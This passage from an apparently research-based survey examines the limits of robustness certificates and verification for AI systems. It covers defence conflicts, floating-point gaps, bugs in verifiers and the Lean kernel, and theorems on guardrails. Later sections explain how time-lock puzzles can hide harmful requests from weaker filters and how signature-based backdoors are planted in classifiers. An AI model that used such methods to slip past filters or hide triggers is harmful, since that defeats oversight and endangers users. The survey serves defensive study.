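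The researchers tested 30 new combinations on two sets of small images. They counted a combination as a conflict if either defence did worse on either set than it did alone. Eight of the 30 conflicted at first, and seven still did after the researchers tuned the settings.

Each rule's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of compatible combinations and the share of conflicts it identifies. Def\Con scored 86%, compared with 36% for the naive rule, which identified no conflicts. A rule that labeled every combination compatible would have scored 50%. Def\Con's score is based on only seven conflicts, of which it predicted five.

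One of the conflicts it missed is especially relevant to certification. Adversarial training had given a network 37% accuracy at judging whether the person in an attacked photograph was under 30. The researchers then pruned the network, deleting some of its parameters to remove any hidden responses learned from poisoned data. Its accuracy under attack fell to zero, and no change of settings prevented this. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 73% to 80%, so a developer who ran only ordinary tests would have thought the model had improved.

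If the network had been certified as robust before the pruning, the certificates would have applied only to the unpruned model, which was no longer in use. Any defence that changes a model's parameters creates a new model, so the developer has to repeat the proofs after the last such change. Fingerprinting avoids this problem because it identifies stolen copies by features the model already has and leaves the parameters unchanged.

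Def\Con checks larger sets of defences one pair at a time. Duddu and colleagues tested five sets of three and found that all five worked. They left out ten pairs in which both defences change the training process, including adversarial training with private training. For that pair, they cite earlier work in which simply combining the two made a model perform worse on new data, and other work that reduced the conflict by redesigning the training.

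### Attackers who help each other

The formula for universal robustness covers one attack at a time, but one attack can make another easier or more effective. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. Someone who tampers with the training data may change the model so that later attacks on it work better. An attack on a finished model may also yield information that makes a second attack easier, and the attackers can sell this information or share the cost of obtaining it.

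The survey found 28 papers on the first possibility and 12 on the second. It also predicts new cases by looking for something that the first attack increases and the second depends on. For six kinds of attack on a finished model, this method predicts that each could help each of the other five. The researchers tested four previously unstudied pairs, and the results matched the predictions. Because the method predicts success for all 30 pairs, it doesn't help much in identifying which ones matter most. But it also predicted that poisoning the training data would not help someone copy the model, and a fifth experiment confirmed this.

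Some proofs hold even when attackers cooperate. The guarantee of differentially private training applies to every possible training set, including one that an accomplice has tampered with. An $\ell_\infty$ certificate holds however much the attacker has learned about the model. Collusion threatens claims that depend on clean training data or on keeping something secret from the attacker. It can also make defenses' measured success rates too optimistic, since testers usually run each attack alone.

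Much of this research on different kinds of risk comes from one group of collaborators, who summarise it in Aalto SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026). Their own experiments mostly use small classifiers, so it is still unclear how often such conflicts occur in systems built on large language models.

### Confidence in many certificates at once

The small chances of error in certificates based on sampling add up. If certificate $i$ fails with probability at most $\alpha_i$, then

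$$\Pr[\text{all } m \text{ certificates hold}] \;\geq\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i .$$

Suppose a developer has 50 threat classes and a certificate at 99.9% confidence for each. The joint guarantee is $1 - 50 \times 0.001$, or 95%. This holds however the errors are related, and assuming that they are independent would raise it only to about 95.1% ($0.999^{50}$). With certificates at 95% confidence, the level that Huang and colleagues used for spam, the same calculation gives a joint guarantee of zero for 20 threat classes.

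Solving this problem takes little extra computation. To be 99.9% confident that all 50 certificates hold, the developer needs a failure probability of at most $0.001/50 = 0.00002$ for each. In the earlier example of randomized smoothing, this raises the number of noisy copies needed for a radius of 1.16 from 688 to 1,077. Even for a million certificates, 2,062 copies each would be enough for the same confidence that they all hold.

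## What a proof leaves out

The confidence level of a certificate allows only for unlucky sampling. Even a proof without sampling shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises, so it guarantees the deployed system's safety only if five premises are true. The specification has to describe the right behaviour, and the input must not have been tampered with already. The computer has to carry out the calculation that the proof describes, the verifier has to be correct, and the surrounding software and hardware have to behave as the proof assumes. Researchers have documented failures of all five.

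### Certificates for the wrong property

The usual specification for an image classifier requires its label to stay the same under any change of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel value. This assumes that changes of that size never alter what the picture shows.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which this assumption fails. The researchers took a classifier of handwritten digits that had correct certificates for 87% of test images at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this limit lets a white stroke fade to 0.6 and a black background brighten to 0.4. The researchers altered test digits within this limit, trying to turn each one into a different digit, and asked people to label the results. People saw a new digit in 37% of cases when a program made the alterations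 and in 88% when the researchers made them by hand.

The classifier mostly kept its old answers, as its certificates correctly guaranteed, even when those answers had become wrong. Its answers matched the people's on only 60% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones.

More generally, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to an image $x$ that makes people see a different digit. If a classifier labels $x$ correctly and has a certificate there for some $\varepsilon \geq \varepsilon^*(x)$, it must be wrong about at least one image in the certified set. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an attacker could turn every possible image into the same uniform grey, so a 3 and a 7 could not both have correct certificates.

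A smaller $\varepsilon$ avoids these errors but leaves out many changes that people would ignore. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in the $\ell_2$ norm, and so does adding a certain amount of random noise. A certificate large enough to cover the noise would also cover the pineapple. They also prove that finding a measure of distance that always matches human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone with such a measure could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

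Certificates for photographs usually cover much smaller changes, such as $8/255$, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues say the conflict is not yet apparent on such images, but they expect it to appear once developers can train networks that resist larger changes.

Specifications for ordinary programs can be wrong too. HACL\* is a library of verified cryptographic code that Firefox and Linux use. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports that in nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. He also wrote in February that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of a newer library, libcrux. By June, Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, had listed four errors in libcrux's verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant in a decompression step. Both libraries implement published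 standards that define the correct output exactly, but no such standard exists for harmless behaviour in a chatbot.

### Certificates for attacked inputs

A verifier certifies the input it receives, which may not be the original. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a stop sign so that a classifier labels it "speed limit". If every image near the altered one also gets that label, the verifier issues a valid certificate for the wrong answer.

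Cullen and colleagues state a theorem that the existence of a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. They illustrate it with a classifier that ignores its input and gives one particular label with probability 0.75. Under randomized smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula gives a certified radius of about 0.34 for every image, including images that show nothing.

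The certificate does help if the attacker's limits are known. Let $x$ be the clean image and $x'$ the one that arrives. If the attacker can move an image by at most $\varepsilon$, and the certificate at $x'$ has a radius $r$ larger than $\varepsilon$, then $x$ lies inside the certified region and

$$\|x' - x\| \leq \varepsilon < r \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f(x) = f(x').$$

The attacker has therefore not changed the answer, although the answer may have been wrong to begin with. Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee. It holds only if the altered input is within a set distance of the original, which the verifier can't check without having seen the original. Someone who covers half the sign with a poster will probably exceed that distance.

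Attacked images often lie close to a boundary between labels, so they may tend to have small radii, but Cullen and colleagues stress that no theory supports using a small radius to detect attacks. They think the absence of a certificate is the only signal an operator can rely on. They also recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because an attacker who knows the radius knows which changes are not worth trying.

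### Theoretical and practical soundness

The proofs in earlier sections treat a neural network as a function of exact numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and they round the result of each step. The order of the steps can then change the answer. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1$ rounds to $2^{53}$, so

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

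A neuron may add up thousands of terms. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the computer processes at once. On some machines, the order also varies from one run to the next.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it reports as proven is true of the network with exact numbers. It is practically sound if the property is also true of the network as it runs on a given computer. Let $\mathcal{E}$ stand for that computer and its software, and let $r(x; \mathcal{E})$ be the set of outputs that it might produce for the input $x$. If each output $z$ lists the differences between the correct label's score and the other scores, practical soundness requires a "proven" verdict to mean that

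$$\forall x \in D \;\; \forall z \in r(x; \mathcal{E}) : \quad z \geq 0,$$

where $D$ is the set of permitted inputs.

The researchers proved that the standard ways of computing bounds can be sound in theory but not in practice. They then tested the consequences with a digit classifier that normally got 98.11% of images right. They built several versions with a hidden fault that reduced accuracy to 0.11% only under particular kinds of arithmetic. One version, running on a single graphics processor with the same library throughout, scored 0.11% when it handled images one at a time and 98.11% in groups of ten.

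Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks. All ten configurations detected the easiest fault. None detected a fault that appeared only when the network ran at a different numerical precision from the verifier, or one that appeared only under a rare order of addition. The fault that depended on precision did occur, but the rare order of addition did not occur in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried, so that fault remained hypothetical. One of the verifiers was β-CROWN, a component of the program that won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026.

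Unlike these faults, rounding can invalidate a certificate without anyone tampering with the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found images that a network misclassified even though they lay inside the range that a verifier had declared safe. Which images were misclassified depended on the software that ran the network.

One remedy is to fix the processor, the precision and the order of every addition, and to have the verifier follow the same steps. Szász and colleagues say that computing bounds this way would be practically sound, but they have not built such a verifier. A verifier that covered every possible order of additions would probably be far too slow. Jia and Rinard suggest networks that compute with whole numbers, which avoids floating-point rounding. If a developer fixes the arithmetic, the computer becomes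 part of the environment $E$ in the formula for universal robustness, and an operator who moves the model to a different processor needs a new proof.

### Errors in verifiers and proof checkers

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. At VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted the answers that were wrong or that reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one. They had to count under two rules because rounding made some counterexamples violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property on the organisers' own machine, while the tolerant rule also accepted one that fell short by up to a millionth.

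| Verifier | Wrong or unsupported answers, strict rule | Wrong or unsupported answers, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The tolerant rule accepts more counterexamples, so more claims of proof count as errors. Most of the errors come from SobolBox, which samples inputs, searches for the worst output nearby, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. This doesn't prove the property, and SobolBox's developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The winner, α,β-CROWN, had no errors under either rule.

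The true number of errors may be higher, because a false proof goes unnoticed if no competitor finds a counterexample. One benchmark avoids this by including only false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, so any claim of proof probably indicates a bug. In the longer term, the organisers want each verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

Programs that check proofs can also fail, as happened in the summer of 2026 with Lean, the proof assistant that Garby and colleagues used for their agent language. Lean's small core, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. On 22 July, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, according to *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open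 problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. So did Nanoda, an independently written checker.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes Lean's developers as saying that Kumar had AI assistance and that they released a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug. Brossard also quotes Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, who expects more such cases: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

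The third case resembles the gap that Szász and colleagues found. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a text function whose compiled code gave a different result from its definition in Lean's logic. The company used this contradiction to write a few lines that Lean displayed as a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and a reader who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen an extra one showing that the proof relied on compiled code.

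None of this gives much reason to doubt proofs written in good faith, because both kernel bugs required a malicious program to run while Lean was checking the proof. But a company that needs a proof to sell its product has a motive to submit a false one, and AI systems have made such bugs easier to find.

### Assumptions about the surroundings

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs can do. It has a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof for ARM processors assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, that the hardware works as documented, and that devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak does not cover leaks through timing. The seL4 project also warns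 that users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties covers.

A list of the assumptions behind a proof makes a system easier to trust, because a reviewer can check a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. But the list can't include assumptions the developers didn't realise they were making.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for failed assumptions in three verified research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. For example, one server's code relied on each request arriving in one piece, and the server crashed when the network delivered only part of a request. Another server's code relied on the network never delivering a message twice, so a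 repeated message could overwrite new data with old. Two more bugs were in specifications. Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could make the tools approve incorrect programs.

A case from April 2026 has the same pattern. Ten AI agents had written a file-compression library and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always restores the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent tested the library on more than 105 million inputs without knowing that the code had proofs. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. It also found that a damaged archive could crash the program. The ten agents had proved nothing about the part that reads archives.

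Failures of this kind also affect products in use. Kobeissi found thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. One involved the order in which a computer stores the bytes of a number, and made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt some data. Kobeissi uses the term "verification theatre" for the gap between what developers advertise as verified and what they have verified. Bhargavan, whose company Cryspen develops libcrux, replies that its documentation lists which modules have proofs and that the rest needs testing like any other code.

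The designs that protect language-model agents depend on similar connections. CaMeL's policies, for instance, work only if every tool labels its data with the correct source. If an email tool labelled a stranger's message as the user's own, the agent could obey every policy and still send money to the stranger.

### The probability that an argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking such failures into account. They were writing about catastrophes that scientists had calculated to be extremely unlikely, such as a disaster caused by a particle collider. Let $X$ be the event that the harm occurs and $A$ the event that the argument against it is sound. Then

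$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

A safety argument provides only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of harm if the argument is sound. If someone has proved that the harm is impossible, this is zero, but the second term remains. Suppose that the premises of a proof hold with 99% probability, and that otherwise the system has a 10% chance of failing seriously in a year. The risk is then

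$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1% a year.

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

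Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, all of which have to be good enough for the purpose. Machine checking mainly improves the calculations. They roughly estimate that people make about one mistake in every thousand simple calculations, and a proof assistant makes far fewer. Machine checking does little for the theory or the model, which is where a developer chooses $\varepsilon$, assumes exact arithmetic or overlooks a device that can write to memory. If the five premises of this section each hold with 99% probability, the chance that at least one fails may be as high as 5%, which would raise the risk in the example to 0.5%.

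The 10% in the example is also too low if somebody is trying to cause the failure, because an attacker who discovers a false premise can exploit it. $P(X \mid \neg A)$ may then be close to 100%, which makes the risk close to 1% even with a 99% chance that all the premises hold.

Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, uncertainty about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than calculated. But when the calculated risk is almost zero, there is hardly any room for it to be lower, so allowing for error nearly always raises the estimate.

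Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the doubt can never be removed. The reply is that a second argument can reduce the doubt if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 0.01%, and the risk in the example falls from 0.1% to 0.001%.

It is hard to make verifiers independent. Two verifiers with the same wrong specification will both certify the wrong behaviour. Separate programs can also fail together if someone looks for a flaw in each. According to a Lean release note (2026), Nanoda did not share the bug in Lean's kernel, but Kumar's false disproof got past Nanoda by exploiting a different bug. Two unrelated bugs would rarely affect the same proof by accident, but here someone had arranged for them to do so.

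### What a bounded guarantee still removes

If the system in the example would have a 10% chance of serious failure without any proof, a remaining risk of 0.1% is a hundredfold reduction. Nobody can measure these probabilities accurately, but the case studies support the view that proof greatly reduces risk. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on their three systems, looking specifically for errors in the verified protocols, and found none. The records of mature but unverified systems showed many such errors. The tests of the compression library found no memory errors in its own code, although older libraries of this kind have had them for decades.

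For AI systems, the guarantees are narrower, but they can still block real attacks. A certificate with a large enough radius rules out every attack that makes only small changes to an image, and CaMeL's fixed plan stops planted instructions from adding steps.

Cullen and colleagues worry that a certificate could still make a system less secure if its operator decides no other protection is necessary. In the formula, removing the other protections raises $P(X \mid \neg A)$. If it rises from 10% to 50%, the risk in the example rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, which cancels part of the benefit of the proof.

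Bhargavan draws the opposite lesson, that reviewers can use a proof to decide where to spend their time. HACL\* has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and only 1,800 unverified lines of supporting code, but users have found most of its bugs in the unverified lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool on the same principle. It skips the verified code and mainly tests the places where that code meets the rest of the system, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

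## Theorems said to rule out universal robustness

Some researchers use theorems from logic, computer science and cryptography to argue that universal robustness is impossible, however well developers write their specifications and check their proofs. Most of these theorems are correct, but they hold only under particular assumptions, and people have drawn conclusions from them that don't follow.

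### Vassilev's theorem and the length of programs

NIST presented Vassilev's proof as showing that there will always be a prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules. Help Net Security soon repeated the claim in a headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

Vassilev starts with a policy $\Pi$, which forbids a set of prompts $\Gamma_\Pi$. He models guardrails as a checker $C$, which receives a statement $T$ and a proposed proof $p$ and returns 1 exactly when $T$ is true and $p$ is a proof of it that the checker can verify. His main theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement $T$ such that

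$$C(T, p) \neq 1 \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The theorem builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any consistent set of mathematical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. A prompt that repeats one word a million times has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a million letters chosen at random almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the text will produce them.

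The statement that Vassilev proves to be beyond the checker is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", or $K(x) > n$. The proof has four steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of at most $n$ bits, and each program outputs at most one prompt. So $K(x) > n$ is true of some forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify this for one of them. Then one could write a program that goes through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof that $K(x) > n$ for some $x$, and then prints that $x$.
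3. The only part of this program that depends on $n$ is the number $n$ itself, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
4. A program of 10,020 bits would then print a prompt that no program of up to a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof.

The argument is sound, but $K(x) > n$ concerns how briefly a program can describe $x$, which has no bearing on whether $x$ is harmful or whether guardrails let it through. Earlier in the article, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of a statement for the checker, though his proof does not cover it. The statement is that $x$ is an adversarial prompt that the policy forbids. If that were unprovable for some forbidden $x$, a guardrail that blocked only what it could prove to be forbidden would let $x$ through.

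A simple policy shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". The set of forbidden prompts is infinite, so the theorem applies, and there are forbidden prompts whose complexity the checker cannot establish. Yet one line of code can block every forbidden prompt. A filter that blocks all prompts would also stop the forbidden ones, whatever the policy. The search in step 2, as Vassilev writes it, also goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, so it needs a way to tell them from permitted ones. Given enough time, a guardrail could use the same method to block them.

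Vassilev has a further theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. Its proof has another problem, because the search program contains the checker and $n$ has to be larger than the whole program. Suppose the checker includes a classifier with 12 billion parameters of 16 bits each, or 192 billion bits. A prompt of a million tokens, at four characters per token, has about 32 million bits, and a program hardly longer than the prompt can print it, so no prompt that fits in the system could have a complexity above $n$. Vassilev covers this case by noting that the checker does not verify the statement that a prompt's complexity exceeds $n$, but that statement is false here, so a good checker shouldn't verify it.

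Vassilev recommends that guardrails be continually updated, and there are better reasons for this than his theorem. He points out that "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history or academic cryptography, or a request for help with an attack. If two people send the same words with different intentions, no filter that sees only the words can be right about both. The adaptive attacks that got past twelve published defences also suggest that attackers will keep finding prompts that a given set of rules misjudges. To make this a theorem, someone would have to define "forbidden" exactly and prove that every filter that passes a given share of legitimate requests also passes some forbidden prompt.

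*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) was inspired by Vassilev's work, and its argument has the same gap. Hasan writes $P(x)$ for the statement that an AI system's output complies with a policy, where $x$ encodes the input, the output and the policy. He proves that for large $n$ no fixed, sound verifier can prove "$P(x)$ and $K(x) > n$". The proof uses only the claim that $K(x) > n$, so $P$ could be any property. Hasan nevertheless concludes that no such verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity.

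Suppose the policy is that a self-driving car must stay at least two metres from every obstacle in a list of measured positions. A program can check this by comparing numbers, however complex the scene is. It can't prove that the scene has no short description, but passengers don't need that proof. Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. This is a sensible design, but if he were right about the cases that worry him, it would fail in exactly those cases, because the verifier's rules would allow no such proof.

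### Rice's theorem and designs that allow checking

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about what programs do. He proved that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI agent writes and decides whether it may run. A program must never perform one forbidden operation, which he calls opening the safe. For any program $M$ and input $w$, an agent can write a new program that runs $M$ on $w$ and opens the safe if $M$ finishes. The new program is safe exactly when $M$ never finishes on $w$. A gatekeeper that judged all such programs correctly could therefore determine, for any program and input, whether the program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved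 in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Pérez-Acle gives an example program a few lines long. It goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when he wrote. In his test, the program checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without opening the safe, but this does not prove that it would stay closed for larger numbers. A proof of the conjecture would certify this program, but agents could build similar ones from other open problems.

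The theorem therefore rules out a general test for all programs, but not a proof about one program. Many such proofs are easy. For instance, it is easy to prove that a program with no instruction for opening the safe will never open it. The formula for universal robustness contains a single system $S$, so proving it doesn't require a general test.

Pérez-Acle also analyzes a cautious gatekeeper, which admits a program only if it finds a certificate of safety and whose certificates are never wrong. Someone can write a program $q$ that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If a certificate for $q$ existed, $q$ would open the safe and the certificate would be wrong. So no certificate exists, and $q$ searches forever and is safe because it never opens the safe. For every such gatekeeper with $n$ bits of checking code, there is a safe program of about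 $n$ bits that it will never admit.

This failure is the opposite of a jailbreak, because the gatekeeper rejects a safe program and accepts no dangerous ones. Incompleteness therefore reduces the usefulness $U_E(S)$ without violating the safety specification. It becomes dangerous only if the gatekeeper accepts every program it can't prove unsafe.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can tell for every possible AI model whether the judge would approve all its outputs. But developers can start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

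Their simplest design runs the judge on each output and substitutes a harmless standard answer for any output the judge rejects, so the system never releases a rejected output. The model must finish its calculation, or there is nothing to judge. An ordinary neural network always finishes because it has a fixed number of layers. An agent that calls a language model in a loop may never finish, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that stops it after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Nobody has a formal definition of harm to put into it, as the work on chatbots showed.

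Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that such designs give only a local guarantee, because a proof about one finite system at one moment doesn't cover what the system becomes after rewriting its own code. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every way a system might modify itself, whether a certified property will survive the next modification. In his view, adding a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs auditing. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

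The theorem again covers every possible case, and the conclusion is too broad. Suppose a system can rewrite anything except the judge and the code that applies it, and this code runs on hardware the system can't alter. The system's behaviour can keep changing indefinitely, and it will still release only approved outputs. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as giving up some generality, since he describes proofs attached to code and other forms of containment as sacrifices. How much an AI system loses by having one part it can't rewrite is a practical question that computability theory doesn't answer. His warning holds for a system with no such restriction, whose developers would need a new proof after each change.

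### Why finite prompts are still too many to check

Real AI systems accept prompts of limited length, so in principle a tester could try them all. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a prompt has 1,000 places. The number of possible prompts is

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = (10^5)^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}.$$

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. If each were a computer that tested $10^{18}$ prompts a second, they would test $10^{116}$ prompts in $10^{18}$ seconds, which is more than twice the age of the universe. That would be less than one in $10^{4800}$ of all possible 1,000-token prompts, and 1,000 tokens is short by current standards.

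A proof can cover many inputs without checking each one. With the same vocabulary, there are $10^{100}$ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt, and Kumar and colleagues' text filter covers them all with 21 checks.

However, no shortcut of this kind works for every program. Pérez-Acle considers programs that run for at most $T$ steps. A gatekeeper can always find the right answer by running such a program in isolation for $T$ steps, but it cannot always find it faster by reading the code. An attacker can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted. If the prediction arrives before the time limit, it is wrong. A gatekeeper that always answers correctly must therefore take about $T$ steps on this program, and a faster one must sometimes err or decline to answer.

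He built such programs for eight gatekeepers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran it for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time.

Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Of 2.2 million programs that Pérez-Acle generated at random, only 1.6% were unsafe. Watching a program for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. But an attacker can delay the forbidden operation until after the test.

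### Filters much weaker than the model

Developers often protect a large language model with a smaller one that screens prompts. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on this arrangement. The filter can be any program that runs much faster than the model and has no access to its weights. It must also pass ordinary prompts with high probability, which excludes a filter that blocks everything.

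The proof relies on a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The standard version uses a number $n = pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are secret primes. To solve the puzzle, one starts with a number $r$, squares it $t$ times in succession, and keeps only the remainder on division by $n$ each time:

$$r \to r^2 \to r^4 \to \cdots \to r^{2^t} \pmod{n}.$$

With $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, ten squarings lead to 16. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use a shortcut. By Euler's theorem, only the exponent's remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1) = 60$ affects the result. Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves a remainder of 4, the answer is $2^4 = 16$. With primes of several hundred digits and a billion squarings, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications. Cryptographers believe that anyone without the primes has to do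 nearly all the squarings one after another, and that extra processors don't help.

Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt. A program that writes text uses random numbers to help choose each word. If those numbers are replaced with random-looking ones that encode a puzzle, the text still reads normally. With information about how the text was written, a model can recover the numbers, solve the puzzle and follow the hidden request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish these numbers from random ones, so it can't distinguish the harmful prompt from a harmless one.

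For the proof, Ball and colleagues take any ordinary model $M$ and construct a malicious version $M'$ that looks for puzzles and obeys what it finds, but behaves like $M$ on nearly all ordinary prompts. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress that the theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to this attack. In an earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede that the model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

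It is also unclear in practice how much weaker the filter has to be. If the model takes $t$ steps per token, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than roughly $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps in sequence, for some constant $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. With $t = 10^{12}$, the filter must be about 16 times faster than the model if $\varepsilon$ is 0.9, but a million times faster if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, a widely known filter, has about 12 billion parameters and is far smaller than the leading models. That loosely fits the assumption, but a theorem about growth rates can't establish whether a particular filter is too weak.

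The theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues question whether such a filter would be useful, since a trustworthy filter with the same abilities could replace the untrusted model. If the filter isn't trustworthy, someone has to align it too.

Ball and colleagues prove a related theorem for filters that read the model's answers, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But the proof also constructs the measure of harm, making harm in an answer as hard to detect as the contents of a time-lock puzzle. They have in mind something like a complicated business plan whose damage becomes visible only after a company has followed it. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

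The theorem means that a proof certifying a language model against all harmful prompts can't treat the model as a black box and rely on a filter that uses little compute. The proof needs some information about the model itself. Ball and colleagues conclude that public auditors should have access to the weights.

### Backdoors in a model that someone else trained

Access to the weights may not be enough if the company that trained the model was dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) considers a customer who pays a company to train a classifier. The company delivers one that works well but contains a backdoor. Anyone with a secret key can slightly change almost any input to make the classifier give a different answer.

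One construction uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the key. The classifier behaves normally unless a small part of the input contains a valid signature. A customer who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has practically no chance of finding a difference from an honestly trained classifier, because that would require forging a signature. The construction works with any classifier, but an expert who reads the code could see that it checks signatures.

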